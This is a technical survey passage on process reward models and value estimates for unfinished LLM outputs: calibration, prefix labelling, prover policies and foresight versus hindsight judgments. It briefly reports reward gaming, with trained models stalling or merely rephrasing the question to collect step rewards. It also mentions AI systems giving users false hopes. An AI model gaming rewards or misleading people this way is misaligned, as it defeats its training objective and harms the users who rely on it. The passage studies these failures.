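The example proves their Theorem 2, which says that Controlled Decoding may score the beginning of the best response below some other prefix, even with unlimited training. Rashid and colleagues consider this a flaw. The reference model is the thing that developers are trying to improve, they say, so it makes no sense to improve it with a score that depends on it. In their view, the score should depend only on preferences between finished responses. They propose the rule

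$$V(y_{1:i} \mid x) = \max_{y_{i+1}} V(y_{1:i+1} \mid x),$$

which gives a prefix the reward of the best response that begins with it. Their method, FaRMA, alternates between learning from comparisons of finished responses and adjusting prefix scores to satisfy this equation.

But a policy that can't find the good ending should not get credit for it, because a user who receives the response worth −6 doesn't benefit from the possibility of a 6. If the policy finds the good ending with probability $p$, the risky prefix is worth $6p - 6(1-p)$ on average, which exceeds 4 only when $p$ is above 5/6.

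Whether $p$ is that high depends on what the system does next. If it finishes the risky prefix three times and a reliable reward model picks the best result, it finds the 6 with probability $1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$ and averages 4.5, so the risky prefix is the better choice. With only two attempts it averages 3, and the safe prefix is better. Guided decoding can also find the good ending if the scorer identifies the right token where the two endings diverge. Scoring a prefix by its best ending is therefore too generous unless the system can reliably reach that ending.

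The exponential average from the first view is a compromise between these rules. It equals the most reward any policy could get from the prefix after subtracting a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the reference model. In this example, it is higher for the risky prefix when $\beta$ is below about 3 and higher for the safe one when $\beta$ is above that.

Another weakness of the exact best case is that it barely distinguishes between early states, because almost any opening can lead to an excellent response if the writer corrects course. The invoicing agent could undo its edits and start again, so nearly every state short of permanent damage has an accepted patch as its best case. FaRMA's Theorem 3 does not rule this out. It guarantees that prefixes of the best response score at least as high as any others, which would still be true if every unfinished prefix got the same top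 score.

FaRMA's summaries of Reddit posts averaged 2.05 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.15 for Controlled Decoding and 0.98 for the unguided model. In dialogue the averages were 1.80, 1.24 and 1.18. No people judged these outputs, and the comparison doesn't isolate the choice between best and average continuations, because FaRMA also has a different architecture, which scores every possible next token at once, and trains on the preference data instead of the reference model's own completions. Rashid and colleagues also ran Controlled Decoding token by token, the variant that had improved helpfulness and harmlessness only a little in the original experiments.

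Choosing between soft and hard labels for a step also means choosing between the average result of the sampled completions and the best one. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) defines the hard label as the maximum over $K$ sampled completions. As *SCAN* (2025) points out, these completions reflect the ability of the model that generates them.

### Prefixes that inherit a label

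Sometimes the continuation policy comes from the dataset rather than from a deliberate choice. Rashid and colleagues showed that training on finished responses leaves prefix scores arbitrary, and to fix this they trained a Bradley-Terry model on prefixes. If a person prefers one response to another, the method treats the first $i$ tokens of the preferred response as preferred to the first $i$ tokens of the other. Nobody compared the prefixes themselves, and Rashid and colleagues concede that people would find this hard to do.

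Their Lemma 2 explains what the scores mean instead. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores of two prefixes $a$ and $b$ satisfy

$$\sigma\big(V(a) - V(b)\big) = P_{\text{data}}(y_a \succ y_b \mid a, b).$$

The right-hand side is the probability, in the data, that a response beginning with $a$ beats one beginning with $b$. It depends on how the dataset's writers continued each prefix and which responses the collectors paired.

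A small example in the later FaRMA paper, the proof of its Theorem 1, shows how this can go wrong. In terms of the invoicing fix, suppose there are four finished patches, W, X, Y and Z. Patches W, Y and Z begin with the same edit, and X begins with a different one. The data contain three comparisons, in which the user prefers W to X, X to Y, and X to Z. W is the best patch, but its opening faces X's opening three times and wins once, so

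$$\sigma\big(V(\text{shared opening}) - V(\text{X's opening})\big) = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The opening of the best patch therefore scores about 0.69 below the opening of X. If the dataset held three more copies of the comparison between W and X, the user's preferences would be the same, but the shared opening would win four times out of six and score about 0.69 above the opening of X.

### Winning more often or winning by more

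Even if the data reflect the right continuation policy, a probability of winning is not an expected reward. Suppose prefix A ends at a reward of 5 with probability 0.2 and at −1 with probability 0.8, and prefix B always ends at 0. The expected reward of A is

$$0.2(5) + 0.8(-1) = 0.2,$$

which is higher than B's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a response from A beats one from B is

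$$0.2\,\sigma(5) + 0.8\,\sigma(-1) \approx 0.2(0.993) + 0.8(0.269) \approx 0.41.$$

A scorer trained on inherited labels would therefore put A about 0.35 below B, while a scorer trained on average rewards would put it 0.2 above. The rankings differ because the logistic function levels off. A lead of 3 already wins 95% of comparisons and a lead of 5 wins almost all of them, so the size of A's rare success has little effect on how often it wins.

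Mudgal and colleagues report expected reward and win rate separately. Their win rate formula counts any higher reward as a win, however small the difference. By that measure, A beats B only 20% of the time.

A win probability also depends on the opponent. Suppose the user already has a patch that scores 4. A response from A would beat it about 15% of the time, and a response from B only 2% of the time. A is then the better prefix to continue, even though its responses usually lose to B's.

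With three or more prefixes, win probabilities may not form a ranking at all. Suppose each of three prefixes leads to one of three endings with equal probability:

- the first to rewards of 20, 40 or 90
- the second to 10, 60 or 80
- the third to 30, 50 or 70

These gaps are so large that the higher reward practically always wins. Each prefix has an average reward of 50, but the first beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because the prefix with the higher score must win more than half the time. Lemma 2 therefore also needs the win probabilities in the data to fit a Bradley-Terry model of prefixes. This condition can fail even when a Bradley-Terry model perfectly describes every choice between finished outputs.

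### What a cautious person would choose

A cautious user might well choose B over A, since A ends worse four times out of five. We can't tell from the scores of 5, 0 and −1 whether they would, because choices between finished outputs don't reveal attitudes to risk.

The answer depends on how likely the best ending must be before the user would give up a guaranteed middle ending and risk the worst one. If the Bradley-Terry scores were utilities, any chance above 1/6 would be enough, so the user would choose A, which offers 20%. A more cautious user might require 30% and would choose B. These two users could make the same choices between finished patches at the same rates and still disagree about which unfinished patch to continue.

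In this case the win probability happens to match the cautious user's preference, but it does not measure caution. Suppose prefix C ends at a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and at −100, with the invoices deleted, with probability 0.1. C beats B about 66% of the time, although its expected reward is −9.1. The win probability counts the deleted invoices as one lost comparison, no worse than a clumsy patch. The best-case rule is even less cautious, because it would rank C above B even if the chance of deletion were 99%. The average ranks C below B only because the reward model scored the deletion as low as −100. Comparisons alone may not produce such a score, since the Bradley-Terry model predicts that even an ending at −10 would lose almost every time. Developers who want scores to reflect a user's caution have to ask about risks directly or make some outcomes off limits.

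### Letting a different model finish the work

All these arguments ask which continuation makes the score accurate or fair. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, asked which one makes it most useful for search and training. They worked on mathematics problems, and their outcome was a correct final answer. They proposed to reward each step for progress, meaning the change in the chance of success, and to measure progress with a separate "prover" policy $\mu$ that finishes the solution in place of the policy being improved, $\pi$. The combined score for a step is

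$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight on progress.

Adding $\pi$'s own advantages would achieve nothing in training, because standard reinforcement learning on the final result already uses them. And if $\pi$ nearly always fails, almost every step has an advantage close to zero. A very strong prover has a similar problem, since it succeeds whatever the step. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with a prover that makes $K$ attempts from each point and keeps a correct one if there is any:

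$$Q^{\mu}(s,a) = 1 - \big(1 - Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big)^K.$$

Suppose $\pi$ succeeds 10% of the time from one step and 30% of the time from another. With four attempts, the chances of at least one success are 34% and 76%, so the gap widens from 20 percentage points to 42. With 32 attempts, the chances are 97% and almost 100%, and the gap shrinks to 3 points. A good prover has to distinguish between the steps that $\pi$ actually takes, without ranking them very differently than $\pi$ does.

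The experiments fit this account. When a 2-billion-parameter model searched for solutions, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. A 27-billion-parameter model gained more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from a prover of its own size. Across the models, search guided by the combined score was over 8% more accurate than sampling complete solutions and choosing among them with a scorer trained on final answers.

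It may seem dangerous to train one model on another model's prospects. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that it does not change the goal, provided that the step reward is an advantage. For text, the advantages along a whole response add up to

$$\sum_t A^{\mu}(s_t, a_t) = R - V^{\mu}(s_0).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given problem, so the response with the highest total is still the one with the highest final reward. The prover's value acts as a potential, as in reward shaping. Jia and colleagues also prove that using values instead of advantages as step rewards can mislead training. An agent that collects 0.6 for every step it spends in a state worth 0.6 can gain by stalling. Similarly, when Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps with a strong prover's values, the trained models merely rephrased the question. The proof for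 advantages allows for errors in the estimates, but its guarantee weakens as the errors or the number of steps grow.

A prover's score can be good for training and still be wrong as a forecast. For example, a different agent's 95% chance of successfully finishing the invoicing fix is weak evidence of whether the user will accept this agent's patch.

Later researchers have kept the idea. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses the combined score as one of its baselines. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, use a prover that must stop thinking and answer at once. They split a model's reasoning wherever it writes something like "Wait" or "Alternatively", and reward each stretch for how much it raises the chance that an immediate answer would be correct. In an existing 32-billion-parameter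 reasoning model, they found that further reasoning on its longest solutions often did not raise this chance and sometimes lowered it.

Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with this reward raised its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 54.5% to 55.9%, while training on final answers alone raised it to 55.0%. For a second model of the same size, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.1% with this reward and to 46.0% with final answers alone. Qu and colleagues expected small gains because the first model had already been through reinforcement learning and the second had learned from the outputs of a model trained that way.

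A prover that must answer at once suits a model that could run out of time at any moment, but it suits the invoicing agent less well. If the agent had to hand over its patch at the halfway point, users would accept only 20% of its patches, so the state would score 0.2. Finding the second copy of the faulty line would not raise the score until the agent had also repaired it.

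## Whether the scores match how often the work succeeds

Once developers have decided who finishes the work, they can check whether a scorer's forecasts are right. If a scorer gives 0.6 to a hundred half-finished fixes and users later accept about sixty of the patches, the scorer is calibrated at 0.6. Published checks of this kind almost always measure success by a correct answer to a mathematics or visual reasoning problem rather than by a person's verdict.

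### Two measures of a forecast

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define the success probability of an unfinished solution as the chance that a given language model, continuing from that point, reaches the correct answer. This is the value of the state when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. To compare scores with success they use two standard measures, among others. The Brier score is the average squared gap between each forecast $\hat{y}_i$ and what happened, $y_i$:

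$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2.$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) groups similar forecasts into bins and compares each bin's average forecast with its success rate. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ forecasts, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{average forecast}_b - \text{success rate}_b\big|.$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose three scorers rate thirty half-finished invoicing fixes, which fall into three groups of ten.

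| Group | Patches accepted | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 7 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Middling | 4 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Weak | 1 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **ECE** | | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Scorer A is overconfident and scorer B is calibrated. Scorer C gives every fix the overall acceptance rate, 12 out of 30, so its ECE is zero even though it scores strong and hopeless fixes the same. The Brier score penalizes this, and C does worse on it than the overconfident A. Even B's Brier score is above zero, because a fix with a 70% chance of acceptance is sometimes rejected.

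### When the order is enough

Scorers A and B put the three groups in the same order, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring fix would make the same choice with either. Any distortion that preserves the order, however severe, would also leave that choice unchanged. For example, with Math-Shepherd's hard labels from eight continuations, a scorer would learn 1.00, 0.98 and 0.57 for the three groups, which preserves the order but gives an ECE of 0.45.

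As Park and colleagues point out, picking the best of several solutions and pruning a beam search depend only on the order of the scores. In their experiments, a better-calibrated scorer was worse at picking solutions. ReasonEval was fairly well calibrated from the start, but using it to choose among 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 75.6% for a single attempt to 62.8%. A scorer from the Qwen family, whose probabilities were much further off, raised it to 86.4%.

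Putting scores in the right order is not enough when a system averages them. Many systems rate a solution by the mean of its step scores, and a distortion can change which solution has the higher mean even if it keeps the scores in order. The same is true of averages of Bradley-Terry scores. Advantages have the same problem because they are differences between scores.

Other uses need actual probabilities. A system that gives up on hopeless work, warns its user or decides how many attempts to make has to know how likely success is. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the number needed for a chance $C$ of at least one success is

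$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. For a 99% chance, that means 2 attempts when $p$ is 0.9, 7 when it is 0.5 and 44 when it is 0.1. The formula also assumes that something can recognise the successful attempt.

Park and colleagues used this formula to set a budget of up to 64 attempts per problem. The Qwen scorer gave its score before any solution existed, without knowing which model would solve the problem. With its original scores, the budget was about one attempt per problem for every model tested. As a result, a 1-billion-parameter model got 22.8% of the MATH problems right, no better than with a single attempt, compared with 47.6% when it used all 64. After recalibration, it got 46.2% right with 64% of the 64 attempts.

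Comparing states at different stages, or from different tasks, also needs a common scale. The coding predictor in *Before the Rollout Ends* lacks one, since its scores rise as a run gets longer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, try to build one for mathematics. Their scorer estimates $h(k)$, the chance that step $k$ makes the first fatal error, and multiplies the chances of avoiding one:

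$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \big(1 - h(k)\big).$$

They pooled finished solutions to different problems and measured how well the scores ranked the correct ones first. On one benchmark, their scorer reached 0.850 out of 1, compared with 0.799 for Li and Li's scorer, which learns only to order steps. So scores that order the steps within one solution well can still be worse at comparing solutions to different problems.

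For unfinished work, however, $S(t)$ is the chance that no fatal error has occurred yet, not a forecast of success. It equals 1 before the first step of every problem and can only fall. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, a forecast should start at 0.2 and rise when a solution goes well.

### The cost of checking a single state

Checking a group of forecasts takes only one completed run per state. With a hundred states scored 0.6, the standard error of the observed success rate is about 0.05. But a success rate of 60% doesn't show that any single forecast is right, because half of the states could have a true value of 0.9 and the other half 0.3.

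To find the value of one state, researchers have to finish the work from it many times. *Le Critique* (2026) describes the result of a single run as an unbiased sample of the value, but one that may have high variance. Park and colleagues ran eight continuations per state and treated the share that succeeded as the state's true value. That share is noisy, which adds $p(1-p)/8$ to the expected Brier score, where $p$ is the true chance of success. This is at most about 0.03, so a Brier score of 0.2 is mostly real error, but much of a score of 0.05 could be noise. Brier scores from studies with different numbers of continuations are not comparable, because a perfect forecast for a state with a true value of 0.5 would score 0.25 against single runs and only about 0.03 against shares of eight.

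### Scorers that expect too much

Park and colleagues tested six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the 500 MATH problems and on 60 harder ones from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Each model generated eight solutions per problem and then continued each prefix of each solution eight times. The Qwen scorer's ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH and from 0.24 to 0.51 on AIME.

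Most of the errors were overestimates. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME, overestimates accounted for 0.402 of the 0.414 Brier score. This model solves about 14% of AIME problems in one attempt, so the scorer gave high scores to a lot of work that later failed.

To correct the scorer, Park and colleagues replaced its single output with three and trained it further on prefixes from 500 other MATH problems. The outputs estimate the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success probability. For the 10th percentile, the training loss penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the true probability should exceed this output nine times out of ten. They used this cautious estimate to decide how many attempts to make on each problem, because a system that relies on an average forecast will make too few attempts on any problem that is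 harder than predicted.

When the middle output was used as the score, the reasoning model's ECE on AIME fell from 0.51 to 0.07. ECE fell only slightly where the scorer was already close to calibrated, as for one model on MATH (0.098 to 0.086). Simpler methods that apply one fixed correction to all scores did worse, especially on AIME.

Some of the improvement on AIME was easy to get. The 1-billion-parameter model solves only 0.4% of these problems, so a scorer that always output zero would have a Brier score of at most about 0.004. The repaired scorer's 0.003 is hardly better, so the results for stronger models are more informative.

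In this repair, separately learned percentiles can cross, so that the 90th comes out below the 50th. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) prevents this by learning the whole curve at once and forcing it to rise. The method substantially improved calibration for scorers that already ranked states reliably, which makes sense because a better scale can't help much when the ranking is unreliable.

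### When a different model finishes the work

An ordinary process reward model gives a prefix the same score whichever model continues it. Park and colleagues suggest that this is why it overrates weak models. Their MATH results mostly fit this explanation, since the weakest model had the largest ECE. On AIME the pattern reversed, and the two reasoning models, which were among the strongest tested, had the largest calibration errors. Perhaps their failed solutions look more convincing. The experiment can't settle this because each model continued only its own prefixes, so the text and the model continuing it always changed together.

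Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two sources of error. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy whose continuations supplied the training labels and $\pi_2$ the policy that will actually finish the work. For a score $r$ and success probabilities $q$,

$$r - q^{\pi_2} = \big(r - q^{\pi_1}\big) + \big(q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2}\big).$$

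The first bracket is the scorer's own error, and the second is the effect of switching policies. Suppose the labels for the half-finished invoicing fix came from an agent that always searches for other copies of the faulty line, so the correct label is 0.8, and the scorer has learned 0.75. If the current agent's true value is 0.6, the score is 0.15 too high, with −0.05 from the scorer's own error and 0.20 from the switch. More training on the same labels would make the forecast worse because it would move the score toward 0.8.

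Qiao and colleagues checked a scorer on visual reasoning problems and found that its errors centred on zero when its training labels and the test came from the same continuation models. When a weak 2-billion-parameter model continued prefixes from the same dataset, the scores were too high on average. The two checks used different sets of problems, so comparing them doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the continuation policy, but it comes closer than Park and colleagues' comparison does.

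An earlier method, BetaPRM, deals only with the scorer's own error. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, note that 10 successes in 16 continuations could easily have been 8 or 12, so a scorer shouldn't treat 10/16 as the exact truth. BetaPRM predicts a success probability $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which together describe a bell-like (Beta) distribution over the true probability. Its standard deviation is

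$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

A score of 0.6 with $\kappa = 5$ means 0.6 give or take 0.2, while $\kappa = 95$ means give or take 0.05. Training rewards the model for giving high probability to the observed count of successes. A search can then stop when the low estimate of the leading solution's score is above the high estimate for every other solution, and otherwise continue from the prefixes whose scores are most uncertain. On visual mathematics, this search used up to 34% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions, with higher accuracy.

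Qiao and colleagues designed BayesianPRM to correct both errors. Twenty small output layers on a shared model each estimate the success probability, and another network learns how much weight to give each estimate for a given prefix. The method then shifts weight towards the lower estimates by multiplying each weight by $e^{-r/0.05}$, where $r$ is the estimate. For example, estimates of 0.6 and 0.7 that start with equal weights would give about 0.61 instead of 0.65.

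They tested the scorers on four visual reasoning benchmarks with two different models finishing the work, using 16 continuations per prefix. These are the averages:

| Scorer | Brier, InternVL3-8B finishes | ECE | Brier, Qwen3-VL-8B finishes | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| BetaPRM | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| BayesianPRM | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

BetaPRM did slightly worse than the standard scorer in this comparison, although developers of a competing method ran it. BayesianPRM did best, but its forecasts were still off by 0.16 to 0.19 on average. Qiao and colleagues then relabelled the fifth of the data used to train the method to judge which estimates to trust, using continuations from InternVL3-8B, the model that would finish the work. This lowered the ECE from 0.19 to 0.13, an improvement about as large as the method itself had produced.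 With the same labels, Park and colleagues' correction had an ECE of 0.19.

With 16 candidate solutions per problem, choosing by BayesianPRM's scores instead of the standard scorer's raised average accuracy modestly, from 55.0% to 56.5%. One would expect a small gain if the choice depends mainly on the order of the scores.

The downward shift assumes that scores are too high. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that it works best when overestimates dominate, and the best strength of the shift varied between benchmarks. If developers improve an agent after training its scorer, the old scores may be too low, and the shift would make them less accurate.

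### Value networks in reinforcement learning

A critic trains alongside the policy, so a change of policy should harm its accuracy less, but it still has to learn from one completed run at a time. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested the critics used in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, on mathematics problems. It used the success rate of 256 continuations from each state as that state's reference value.

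For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of the critic's estimates within 0.05 of the reference started low and rose to 65% over training. Averaging nine continuations got within 0.05 for 70–90% of states. Nine continuations are this accurate only because most states are almost certain to succeed or to fail. At a true value of 0.5, the standard error of their average is 0.17. The critic was worse at ranking states. For most of training, it picked the best of five possible next steps from the same state at close to chance.

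The critic did well on the usual measure, explaining 70–90% of the variance in the results. One likely reason is that most of this variance is between easy and hard problems. A critic that distinguishes easy problems from hard ones will predict results well even without identifying which step of the solution matters.

Those were 2024 models, but later critics have similar problems. *TPPO* (2026) checks whether a critic's estimate moves in the right direction as a solution unfolds. The estimate did so 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint tested and 45.9% at the last, so training did not help. *Hista and Numca* (2026) finds that critics' estimates regularly collapse into a simple baseline that gives no useful guidance. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes a related problem, "value flattening", and traces it to the loss, which favours similar values throughout a response.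 A clear example is training in which every prefix of a run has the run's final result as its target.

The critic's initialisation is another source of error. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that developers commonly initialise the critic from a reward model, because both turn a response into a single number, and that PPO with the usual setup fails on long reasoning. A reward model trained only on finished responses has not been trained to estimate the value of unfinished ones.

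*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a critic's value did not fall at the step containing an error that later led to a contradiction. The paper explains that a critic forecasts the final result and does not judge the current step. This explanation is incomplete, because if the error lowered the chance of success, a good forecast would have fallen at that step too.

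Other papers report better results. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, have the critic write out its reasoning before it gives a number, which improved its accuracy and its rankings. *S3AC* (2026) trains the critic beforehand on runs from several policies and gets more accurate values early in training, though the advantage shrinks as an ordinary critic catches up. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a frozen critic, calibrated once, scored truncated mathematics solutions about as accurately as complete ones.

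This last result is compatible with the failures. A critic can tell whether a solution is going well without being able to tell how much the latest step changed its prospects, which is harder. How much the second failure matters depends on the training method. *Le Critique* notes that if the advantage compares the actual final result with the critic's value (the setting $\lambda = 1$), a poor critic makes training noisier but does not bias it. A lower $\lambda$ introduces bias.

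### Calibration to people's verdicts

If the outcome is whether a user accepts the patch, the same definitions apply, but a score of 0.6 becomes ambiguous because people disagree. The value now averages over users as well as over finished patches. One half-finished fix might always lead to the same patch, which 60% of users accept. Another might lead to a patch that everyone accepts in 60% of attempts, and to one that nobody accepts in the rest. A score of 0.6 is calibrated for both, but they require different decisions. The formula for attempts gives a 99% chance of at least one success in six tries, which is correct for the second fix. For the first, six tries produce six copies of one patch, and 40% of users reject them all. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would need several continuations from each state and several people to judge each result.

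Graded verdicts add another difficulty because reviewers may use the same scale differently. If one reviewer habitually gives decent work 7 out of 10 and another gives it 5, a forecast of 6 is right on average but wrong for both. *PEBS* (2026) makes this objection to reward models that pool everyone's ratings, since they fit an average rater who may match no actual person. Developers could instead forecast a particular user's rating or the full spread of ratings. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) takes the second approach, training automated raters to predict the distribution of human judgments and treating disagreement as information rather than noise.

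Researchers can check Bradley-Terry scores only by the win rates they predict, because a single score has no fixed zero. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares predicted and observed win rates for pairs of finished responses and brings them closer with a simple correction. However, some of its preference labels come from GPT-4, not people.

Scorers may also be least reliable where people disagree most. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.43 between one 8-billion-parameter model's scores and human preference ratings across 500 examples, but 0.25 on the 60% with the most disagreement. These correlations measure how well the scores order the examples, not how well they are calibrated, and some of the drop could occur because average human ratings are less stable on divisive examples.

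All of this work concerns finished responses. No published study appears to test directly whether scores for unfinished work match how often people later approve the result, and the above studies of unfinished states all use correct answers instead of approval. A company could run a basic test inexpensively by recording its scorer's forecast halfway through each coding run and comparing it with the user's eventual decision across a few hundred runs. One verdict per run would be enough to show whether runs scored 0.6 are accepted 60% of the time overall. Checking whether the score is right for a particular state or user would take repeated continuations and repeated judgments.

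## Whether judgments made before the outcome agree with judgments made after it

A user who reads a plan and approves it is making a foresight judgment, an evaluation given before the consequences are known. A hindsight judgment is given after the person has seen them. Experiments with plans, research ideas and shopping advice suggest that the two often disagree. This matters because, if they usually agreed, developers could reward an agent for early approval without waiting for the outcome.

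### Choosing between two plans

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested whether people can tell which of two plans will help them more. On their website, Planorama, 126 users answered 300 questions, half of them mathematics problems and half trivia that takes several look-ups. Language models wrote two plans for each question without giving away the answer. Most users first read both plans and chose the one they expected to make them faster and more accurate, or declared a tie. The website then gave them one of the two at random, regardless of their choice, and showed its steps one at a time. Users had three minutes to answer, with a calculator for mathematics and a search tool for trivia. The study measured the outcome by the speed and correctness of their answers rather than by their later opinions of the plan. It collected 5,584 comparisons between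 plans and 4,388 attempts to answer a question by following one.

Raw success rates would be misleading, because a skilled user may succeed with a bad plan and nobody could try both plans on the same question. Balepur and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together. An item here is a question paired with a plan. The probability that user $j$ answers item $i$ correctly on the first try is

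$$\sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the user's skill, $\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty and $\gamma_i$ is how sharply the item separates skilled users from unskilled ones. With $\gamma_i = 1$, a user of skill 1 succeeds 73% of the time at difficulty 0 and 50% of the time at difficulty 1. A matching formula predicts that correct answers take longer on harder items, so both accuracy and speed affect the estimate of $\beta_i$. Since the two plans in a pair address the same question, the one with the lower difficulty counts as more helpful.

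The table shows how often different ways of choosing picked the more helpful plan. Ties count as half, so guessing would score 50%.

| Basis for the choice | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Preference of most users | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Results of a GPT-4o agent that followed both plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

On trivia, all six reward models matched users' preferences (59.7–66.3%) better than they matched what helped users. On mathematics, only two of the six did. All six did worse than chance at predicting which plan would help the GPT-4o agent, scoring between 35% and 43%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using a general reward model to choose plans for an agent.

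Part of the explanation is that people and models respond to a plan's appearance. Balepur and colleagues tried to predict the choices from five simple features, such as the number of steps and how many words the plan shares with the question. These features explained 12–14% of the variation in users' preferences and 37–58% in the models', but almost none of the variation in helpfulness. One cue was partly reliable, since users liked short plans and short plans did help on trivia.

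Balepur and colleagues also read all 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. One question asked about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works. Users preferred a plan that told them to find his "biggest box office hit" to one that asked for his "major films". Five of the people who followed the preferred plan typed that phrase into the search tool and landed on an irrelevant page. The preferred plan succeeded 67% of the time, and the other succeeded 100% of the time. It would be hard to foresee this without trying the search. In a separate sample of 100 failed executions by users and the agent, most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly, so checking that every step in the plan was correct would not have prevented them.

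### How much of the disagreement is noise

Each plan had only eight or nine executions, so the study sometimes probably identified the wrong plan as more helpful. Suppose one plan leads 80% of users to the answer and the other 70%. With nine attempts each, the better plan would come out ahead only about 69% of the time, and even a perfect judge would match the study's verdict no more often than that. If users pick the truly better plan with probability $p$, the verdict is right with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, the two agree with probability

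$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\big(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

With $q = 0.69$, the observed 52.0% and 55.7% would correspond to users being right about 55% and 65% of the time. The actual verdicts may be more reliable than in this example because they also use speed. Each percentage also has a standard error of about 4 points, since there are only 150 pairs of each kind. The data therefore can't rule out a modest ability to choose well. Balepur and colleagues report that five runs of their fitting procedure agreed perfectly on which plans were better. This shows that the calculation was stable, but new users might still have produced different verdicts.

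Another of their analyses avoids the problem because it doesn't require knowing which plan was better. The website assigned plans at random, so some users received the plan they had chosen and others received the one they had rejected. The two groups rarely differed in accuracy or speed. This also answers the objection that people may know which plan suits them, even if the majority's choice is a poor guide.

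The result is about plans of similar quality, which Balepur and colleagues had checked by hand. They excluded only seven users for failing attention checks, some of which paired a sensible plan with a clearly incorrect one. People can evidently reject a hopeless plan, but they had trouble choosing between two reasonable ones, which is the choice that most often remains after a search has discarded the worst plans.

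### Research ideas before and after the experiments

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) studied plans that take far longer to carry out. They recruited 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each on a randomly assigned idea for improving how people prompt language models. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas and a language model wrote 24. Expert reviewers scored the ideas from 1 to 10 before anyone tried them, and a new panel scored the finished papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

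| Average score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Beforehand, reviewers clearly preferred the AI ideas. Afterwards, the human ideas scored higher, but there were so few projects that this reversal could be due to chance. Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and that difference was statistically significant. The second panel probably wasn't just harsher, since the human ideas' effectiveness scores hardly fell. Within each group, the scores before and after were only weakly correlated (between −0.32 and 0.21), but about twenty ideas per group are too few to measure a correlation well.

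The reviewers' comments suggest one reason for the gap. Several had written that an idea would make a good paper if the experiments worked, but a forecast must also account for how likely they are to work. A developer who collects opinions of an agent's plans could easily get similarly conditional praise, and would then reward ambitious plans that rarely work. Reviewers of the finished papers also noticed missing baselines, high computing costs and other weaknesses that almost nobody had mentioned in advance.

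### Shoppers before and after they learn what they bought

An AI system can also make foresight judgments worse by giving people false hopes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express this with two kinds of value. Let $z$ be a person's state of mind after talking to an AI system, $s$ the true state of the world, and $EU(s,z)$ the expected utility of what the person goes on to do. Then

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big].$$

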